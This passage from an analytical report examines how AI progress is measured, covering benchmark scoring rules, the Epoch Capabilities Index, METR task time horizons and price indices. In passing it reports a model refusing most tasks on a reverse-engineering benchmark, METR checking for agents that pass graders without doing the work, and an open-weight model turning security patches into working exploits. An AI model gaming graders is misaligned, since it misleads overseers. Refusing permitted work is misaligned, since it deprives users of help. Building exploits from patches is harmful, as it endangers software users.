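| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's developers |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | Alibaba |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

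GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 swap ranks depending on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8, partial credit rises by about a tenth and full completion by more than half, so the improvement looks much larger if only finished work counts.

OpenAI published only a partial-credit score for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, which doesn't show how many jobs it finished. Simular's agent completed 28% of jobs with almost the same partial credit, while Claude Fable 5 completed 36.1% with 72.9% partial credit, according to Vellum, a software company that reproduces Anthropic's figures. OpenAI also used an offline subset, which *RSIAgent (2026)* puts at 82 of the 108 tasks. On that subset, under the official settings, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, just below Astra, according to the official leaderboard figure that OpenAI cites. Anthropic reports 75.4% for Opus 5, which would put it ahead.

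The handling of refusals and repeated attempts can also change a score. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI let an older Claude model take over when Claude Fable 5.1 refused a task. On SRE Bench, a test of reverse engineering, this happened in 195 of 262 tasks. Fable scored 22.9% with the older model's help and 10.7% without it. On the same benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt at each task, and 99.2% when a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

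A stricter rule counts a question as correct only if every attempt succeeds. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the newer Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt would score about the same. In December 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a test of this kind, Humanity's First Exam, which asks easy questions repeatedly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model got 92.4%. For someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, the remaining 7.6% may matter more than another gain in research mathematics.

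Scores in the same comparison can cover different numbers of tasks. In November OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged about 60%, full marks on those nine would add 3 points to its score and zeros would subtract more than 4. Astra would still lead in either case, by between about 2.5 and 10 points.

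### The defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, argues in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and some fixes already work.

Held-out problems can help show whether access to a benchmark has raised a model's score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which led to suspicion about its models' scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems at the time, and that the other 20 were held back. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20. About three would be expected if access made no difference, so there was no sign that it had helped, although eight problems is a small sample. GPT-6 Astra's newer result is stronger evidence, because it missed only one problem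 in the whole private set and so must have solved all or nearly all of those OpenAI had never seen.

Independent runs address differences in harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests every model in the same setup. This makes the comparison between models fairer but leaves the benchmark's broken tasks in place.

Broken tasks may also distort rankings less than scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the order of models broadly similar. This would happen if wrong answer keys penalised every good model equally. Leaked answers can distort rankings more, because one company may have trained on them while another did not.

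Agreement across tests is the best safeguard against a misleading score. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on every capability test for which OpenAI's table gives both scores. OpenAI chose the tests, but a single faulty benchmark or leak would not easily explain so many results. Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is less secure. Astra scores higher on FrontierMath but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where it gets 57.2% to Fable's 65.0%. Scales that combine many benchmarks depend on agreement across tests.

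### What one score can support

A benchmark score applies to a specific model, harness, test version and scoring rule, and it has a margin of error. On 41 problems, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 (87.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.0%) on FrontierMath could easily be chance. GPT-5 Pro solved a different set of six problems in each of its two runs.

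Readers can check such limits only if someone publishes them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A second score for SWE-bench Verified would have helped show whether coding ability was levelling off or models were failing because of faulty tests.

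A high score on private problems is good evidence that a model can do such tasks in that setup, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't. Astra, for example, scored both 17.5% and 98.0% on the same games. Measuring the rate of progress requires at least two scores from the same test under the same conditions, both well above zero and well below the highest score possible given the test's faulty items.

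## Combined capability scales and task time horizons

A single test is informative for only a few years, so tracking progress for longer requires combining many tests. Epoch AI does this with a statistical index that estimates each model's ability from its scores on whatever benchmarks it has taken. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures every task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The two measures largely agree about which models are better and by how much, but progress looks steady on Epoch AI's index and exponential on METR's scale.

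### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper, in which Ho and colleagues gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the curve from the previous section, with C for the model's ability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and an added slope, α, for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, α is high and scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. If it mixes easy and hard problems, α is lower and scores climb more gradually.

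Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y two units above X. On the harder one, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z two units above Y. Z is therefore four units above X, even though X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

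Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have been only loosely connected to the rest.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all abilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses larger numbers, with GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between scores have no meaning, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Astra's score is about a third higher than GPT-4's,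 but this does not mean that Astra is a third more capable.

A single number per model also leaves out the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models show the reverse. A later section covers whether a single measure of ability is enough.

### A faster rate since 2024

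The fitting procedure uses no information about release dates or training compute, yet the ability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55 units.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, found that the best ECI score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Progress on this index has neither slowed nor clearly sped up again since then. The steady rate mentioned earlier is 14 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months before it, a rate of about 16 points a year.

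The speed-up may be confined to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster growth on three measures but notes that all three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, two fields with checkable answers that laboratories have targeted. WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up. Models attempt these problems without external tools, a setup that has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change in slope. There is therefore good evidence of a speed-up in work with checkable answers, but little evidence of one in other work.

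### From human working time to a time horizon

METR introduced its method in March 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks. The first has 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, supplied many of the tasks in between.

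METR puts the tasks on one scale by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time a tester took when checking the task.

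An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and s is the steepness. At t = h the chance is one half. To find the 80% time horizon, set p to 0.8, which gives t = h × 4^(−1/s). The steepness therefore fixes the ratio between the two horizons.

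Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually large gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's original figures, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is 289/27, or 10.7, so

s = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58

At this steepness, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus has about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If each doubling halved the odds instead (s = 1), a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes.

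How much Opus 4.5 improved on older models depends on the success rate used. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, two-thirds longer than the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. It was better than they were at long tasks but no more reliable on short ones.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

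### Doubling times

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table compares the old suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with the new one, TH1.1. The last column converts each doubling time into yearly growth.

| Period and suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, TH1 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
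| Since 2023, TH1 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, TH1 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR's figures in this table support annual growth rates as different as 4-fold and 17-fold. Some of the difference reflects the starting date, since growth was faster after 2024. The rest comes from the change of tasks. On the old suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. On the new suite, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones, and it considers the new suite better overall.

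*METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the January release, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute. The section on training compute covers the same argument, that the speedup from scaling RL is a one-off.

On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its own regularisation, a penalty that keeps a curve fitted to few data points from taking an extreme shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. At one doubling every four months, 20% equals about six weeks of progress. The table predates the correction, so its shortest doubling times are probably a few per cent too short.

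A more serious problem was that the tests had too few tasks that the newest models failed. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. That is a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month doubling rate. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours, so the true change could have been anything from a slight decline to an elevenfold gain. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

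When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond them to estimate the 50% horizon, and the estimate depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Suppose a model succeeds at 75% of eight-hour tasks and METR has none much longer. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the 50% horizon is 24 hours. If each doubling cuts them by a third, as for Opus 4.5, the horizon is 52 hours.

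METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report*, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it gave three values instead of one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust. METR's series had no reliable measurements at the frontier between the spring and November of 2026, so it could not have shown a slowdown or an acceleration during that period.

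### The update of November 2026

METR replaced the chart on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended ones.

Accounts of the update report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The earlier estimate for the period since 2023 was 4.3 months, with an interval of about 3.5 to 5.3. The new figure is consistent with continued exponential growth and does not support a slowdown on this measure. It is not good evidence of a further speed-up either, because it falls within the earlier interval and, in particular, because the tasks changed again.

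Human completion times, an old weakness of these measurements, are a problem again with longer tasks. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If estimators overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the shorter ones right, the best models would appear one doubling, or about four months, further ahead than they are.

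In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted nine days after the update, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter by rerunning METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

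An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor changes the estimated horizons but not their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate too. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizons would be growing faster than METR's estimates.

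The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The article says the researchers considered none useful, although METR's own summary used the milder phrase "borderline-useful". In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Because these results cover only one date, METR would need to repeat the tasks with later models to show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding.

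### The same record on different scales

The index and the time horizon measure much the same thing in different units. Ho and colleagues matched the two for models that had both and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with ability:

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit explains 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks generally do worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that shared enough models with METR's data. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, reasonably close to METR's measurements. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually, doubling about every four months.

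A rise of 15 points a year on the published index, with time horizons doubling three times a year, equals 5 points per doubling. As a rough check, the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 works out to 5.2 points per doubling on METR's old task suite and 4.1 on its new one.

The table shows a hypothetical series of models that gains exactly 5 points per doubling. It also lists each model's score on a single benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2.

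| Year | Index | Gain | Time horizon | Gain | Benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | – | 1 hour | – | 12% | – |
| 1 | 155 | 15 | 8 hours | 7 hours | 73% | 61 points |
| 2 | 170 | 15 | 64 hours | 56 hours | 98% | 25 points |
| 3 | 185 | 15 | 512 hours | 448 hours | 99.9% | 2 points |

Progress looks steady on the index and very rapid in hours, while benchmark scores are close to the maximum. All three columns describe the same models in the same order, and measuring those models further could not show which column gives the true rate of progress.

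In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that judging whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The even spacing of the ECI's units comes from the assumed shape of the curve that links ability to scores. Hours are real units, but an extra hour of task length is a far larger improvement for a model with a ten-minute horizon than for one with a month-long horizon.

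Whether progress appears to be slowing also depends on the scale. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to five, progress would look slower on a logarithmic plot. But the horizon would still grow more than fivefold a year, and on a linear plot the hours added each year would keep increasing.

Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the capability scale. If one laboratory took twelve months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took six, the second was twice as fast, because both covered the same range of capability. Nobody can compare the frontier's speed in 2023 with its speed in 2026 this way, because the frontier covers each range only once.

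A sudden change of pace is an exception, because the growth rate jumps by the same factor on any scale that converts smoothly into the index. Suppose the index rises by 8 points a year until a certain month and by 15 a year afterwards. Just before and just after that month, models are at nearly the same level, so a point converts into nearly the same number of doublings of the time horizon, or of hours. The growth rate therefore jumps by a factor of about 1.9 on all of these scales. Stretching one end of a scale can, however, create or remove a gradual change.

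The speed-up of 2024 is the best candidate for an acceleration in this stronger sense, because the ECI and METR's horizons both rise faster from about then. The evidence isn't conclusive, because analysts compare average rates over a year or more on each side of the break, and the break could also reflect reasoning models improving at the kind of task that both measures favour. Claims of a more recent acceleration need the same scrutiny. For example, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), citing an assessment by METR, reports that Anthropic's pace on the company's internal index has nearly doubled since October 2025.

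### Objections to the time horizon

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but criticized the graph's vertical axis. He thought it was flawed to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and a model's ability by the length of task it gets right half the time. One task, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

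METR measures a task's difficulty by the time human experts need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports this with the finding that expert time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. A bad measure of difficulty would not predict success this well, but expert time may not predict it as well outside software.

The objection to the 50% bar matters more for users than for forecasters. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 50% success rate can therefore be reliable on some tasks, and users who learn which ones can depend on it for them. METR also reports that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, so a stricter bar changes the length of the horizon far more than its growth rate. METR doesn't report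 a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Extending the original curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

The small number of long tasks also drew criticism. The Decoder wrote that METR's test covers "only 14 samples". The full suite had 170 tasks at the time, but METR counted only 14 of eight hours or more. It more than doubled that number in January and added much longer tasks in November. This made the estimates more precise, but after the January expansion the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times.

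Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR had already listed several ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, none requires interacting with another agent, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR also states that most of the people it hires attended a university ranked in the world's top 100, and that they lack the background a regular employee would bring to each task. It therefore believes its human times are often too long for an employee who knows the project.

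METR concedes much of the point about tidiness. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Witkin's objection therefore refutes the inference that AI with an eight-hour horizon can automate a working day, but it is weaker against the claim that progress on well-specified tasks has been exponential.

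Laboratories may also have trained towards tasks like METR's. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which prevents models from memorising answers, and it checks runs for agents that satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. But a company could still use RL on thousands of other software tasks with automatic tests, which would raise the time horizon faster than ability at work in general. Models did worse on the judgment tasks in the November update, which is some evidence of this effect.

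The suite can also understate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, describes agents that built a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The jobs were exceptionally well specified, with a clear standard to build to. On less tidy work, the discrepancy is large and in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks.

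## Prices as evidence of efficiency

The ECI and time horizons don't measure what a model costs to use. Companies publish their prices, usually in dollars per million tokens, so outsiders can track how much buyers pay for a given level of capability. A steep fall in price suggests that developers need less computation to deliver that capability, but prices also fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

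### What goes into a price

The price of a task is a product of four factors:

price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

The number of tokens depends mostly on how long the model reasons. The number of operations per token is roughly twice the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), so models with fewer active parameters are cheaper to run. Better chips, and software that uses them more fully, lower the cost per operation. Competition lowers the markup, which falls below 1 when a company sells below cost to win customers. If competition cuts the markup from 3 to 1.5, the price halves even though the model is no more efficient.

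A developer can also train a small model on extra text until it matches a larger one, which makes each answer cheaper but can make training more expensive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models that anyone can download. Recent ones use about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Part of the fall in prices therefore comes from spending more on training to save on use, and is not evidence of the gains in training efficiency discussed earlier.

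### Prices at a fixed benchmark score

Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match each of several well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. Prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In March 2023, the cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored higher for $0.12. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a 40-fold fall per year, while those two prices alone give 27-fold.

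The threshold in this example is low, since GPT-4 scored 33% on four-option questions, where guessing would earn 25%. The 900-fold rate matches the fitted line for GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, and that line is based on four models released within seven months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were the most recent and might not last, and its data end in early 2025. The series also leaves out the first factor in the formula, tokens per task, which grew quickly once reasoning models arrived.

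### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens. They took the token counts from Epoch AI and recovered old prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

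where t is time and the logit transformation is the one used earlier for saturating tests. β₂ gives the yearly change in the cost of running the benchmark at a constant score. The main estimates use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them, since a buyer who cares about cost would choose among those.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
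|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

The figures are yearly price reductions with 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues summarise them as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The coding estimate uses only 13 observations and is compatible with no fall.

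The last two columns are an attempt to isolate algorithmic progress. Any company can host an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the open-weight price trend as mostly the result of technical progress. They divide it by 1.43 to remove the yearly improvement in hardware, which leaves an estimate of about threefold algorithmic progress a year.

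They attribute the difference between closed and open-weight trends to shrinking markups. The ratio between the first two columns is 1.15 for the science questions and 2.5 for the mathematics questions. But a company charges the same price per token for both subjects, so a shrinking markup should affect them about equally. Either the difference has causes besides shrinking markups, or the estimates are too noisy for these ratios to be meaningful.

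The threefold figure also depends on the choice of models. When every open-weight model is included, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improved. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the added models were pursuing different goals, such as speed. The rate also varies with capability. The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

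### Cheaper AI and dearer frontier AI

In the same data, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen while prices fall.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 0 | $10 | 50,000 | $0.50 |
| Best model, year 1 | $1 | 1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| Cheapest model in year 1 as good as the best in year 0 | $1 | 50,000 | $0.05 |

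The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the new best model uses twenty times as many tokens, so someone who always wants the best model pays twice as much per task. Someone satisfied with last year's quality pays a tenth of what they used to. Whether AI is getting cheaper therefore depends on the quality the buyer wants.

The more expensive model may still cost less per success. Suppose the old model completes a quarter of some difficult tasks, the new one completes three quarters, and checking the results costs nothing. Each success then costs $2.00 with the old model and $1.33 with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that this "cost of pass" fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another.

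Rising costs mean that some benchmark progress is unavailable to a buyer on a fixed budget. In the main sample, GPQA scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but only by 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run constant, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. On the mathematics and coding benchmarks, the adjustment removed less than a fifth of the progress. It made no difference for the seven models that set GPQA records, but with so few models, and costs rising over time, the regression can hardly separate the effect of cost from the trend over time.

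Toby Ord attributes the cost of longer reasoning to RL, which he thinks helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast, and that the data behind Ord's claims about RL are thin. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post retelling Epoch AI's argument, gives an example. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. Even at three times the price per token, the total cost would have fallen by about two thirds.

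The price per token predicts the total cost even less well for agents. They feed accumulated material back into the model at each step, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that this repeated input drives the cost of coding agents, even with discounts for text the system has already processed. Token use also varies widely between runs of the same task. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, a basic agent cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and about $0.055 with a GLM model, at list prices from October 2026. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

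### A price index for the whole market

Statistical offices usually measure software prices by following each product over time. That works badly for AI, because companies tend to introduce a better model at the old model's price. Each product's price stays flat while the buyer gets more for the money.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusts for this with a regression:

log p = α + βθ + δₜ

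p is a model's list price per token, θ is its capability, estimated from 64 benchmarks, and δₜ is an effect for each month. A falling δₜ means the same capability has become cheaper. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price adjusted for capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Tracking individual models over time gives a fall of only 7% a year.

Even 40% is far less than the 80% to 90% implied by a fivefold to tenfold decline. The main reason is probably that Zhu gives every model on the market equal weight, including old ones that few people would still choose, whereas Gundlach and colleagues track the models that offer the best value. In a subset of 56 models from 2025, prices fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and 22-fold when Zhu weighted the models by use.

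The result also depends on the dates chosen. Zhu's first version ran to August 2026 and reported that prices fell 52% a year. But the August prices came from a different source, and the median change among 203 models priced in both July and August was zero. Zhu now ends the series in July. Starting it one month later would lower the rate of decline from 40% to 35% a year, and two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total fall.

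The index did not fall in the last seven months of the series, from January to July 2026. At its average rate it would have dropped about 26%, which is outside Zhu's interval for those months, so on this measure the decline paused. But a seven-month pause is weak evidence about the longer trend, because half the index's fall came in two months.

Zhu's first version also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The revised paper withdraws that claim because three ways of calculating the trend give results that differ even in direction.

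| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 – July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Overlapping 7-month windows | September 2025 – July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Overlapping 13-month windows | March – July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Artificial Analysis measured each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The series therefore cannot show whether a model's token use per task changed over its life.

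In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the estimate covers the period since 2023 and uses the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu has task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest prices, too few to confirm or contradict the estimate. The two results are compatible if the lowest price for a given capability kept falling while the typical list price did not.

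All these estimates are affected by weaknesses in the benchmarks they use. When Zhu removed six older benchmarks that showed possible signs of leaked answers, the ranking of models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated yearly price decline shrank by 0.17 to 0.51 log points, depending on how the calculation handled errors in the capability scores. As with the ECI, a scale can rank models correctly and still get the distances between them wrong, and a price index depends on those distances. List prices also omit discounts, so the prices that large customers pay may have changed differently.

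### The lag of open-weight models

A developer can charge a premium for a capability only until someone else offers it. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. In the data from *The Price of Progress*, most of the best bargains at low and middle prices were open-weight models, while closed models had the highest scores. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is another measure of how quickly a capability spreads.

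Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months, or 7 points. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model, scored 151.6 with an interval of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 with an interval of 155 to 166.

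The lag in months and the gap in points also don't quite match. At the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals about seven months. The mismatch may arise because the lag is counted from the first closed model at the same level, while the gap is measured to the best closed model available. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this distinction using the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 by the time GLM-5.2 came out.

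The lag varies by subject too. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on its index of cyber capabilities. Developers may tune open-weight models to popular benchmarks, which would make the lag look too short on a general index. Six months is still a short delay for a dangerous skill. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on the cyber index, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

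A steady lag between open and closed models does not show that the frontier is moving quickly. If both slowed to half their present speed and stayed 8 points apart, the lag in months would double. If only the closed models slowed, the lag would shrink, and buyers might see cheap models improving rapidly while the frontier stalled. The lag also does not reflect hardware costs, since the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

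## Internal records of AI laboratories

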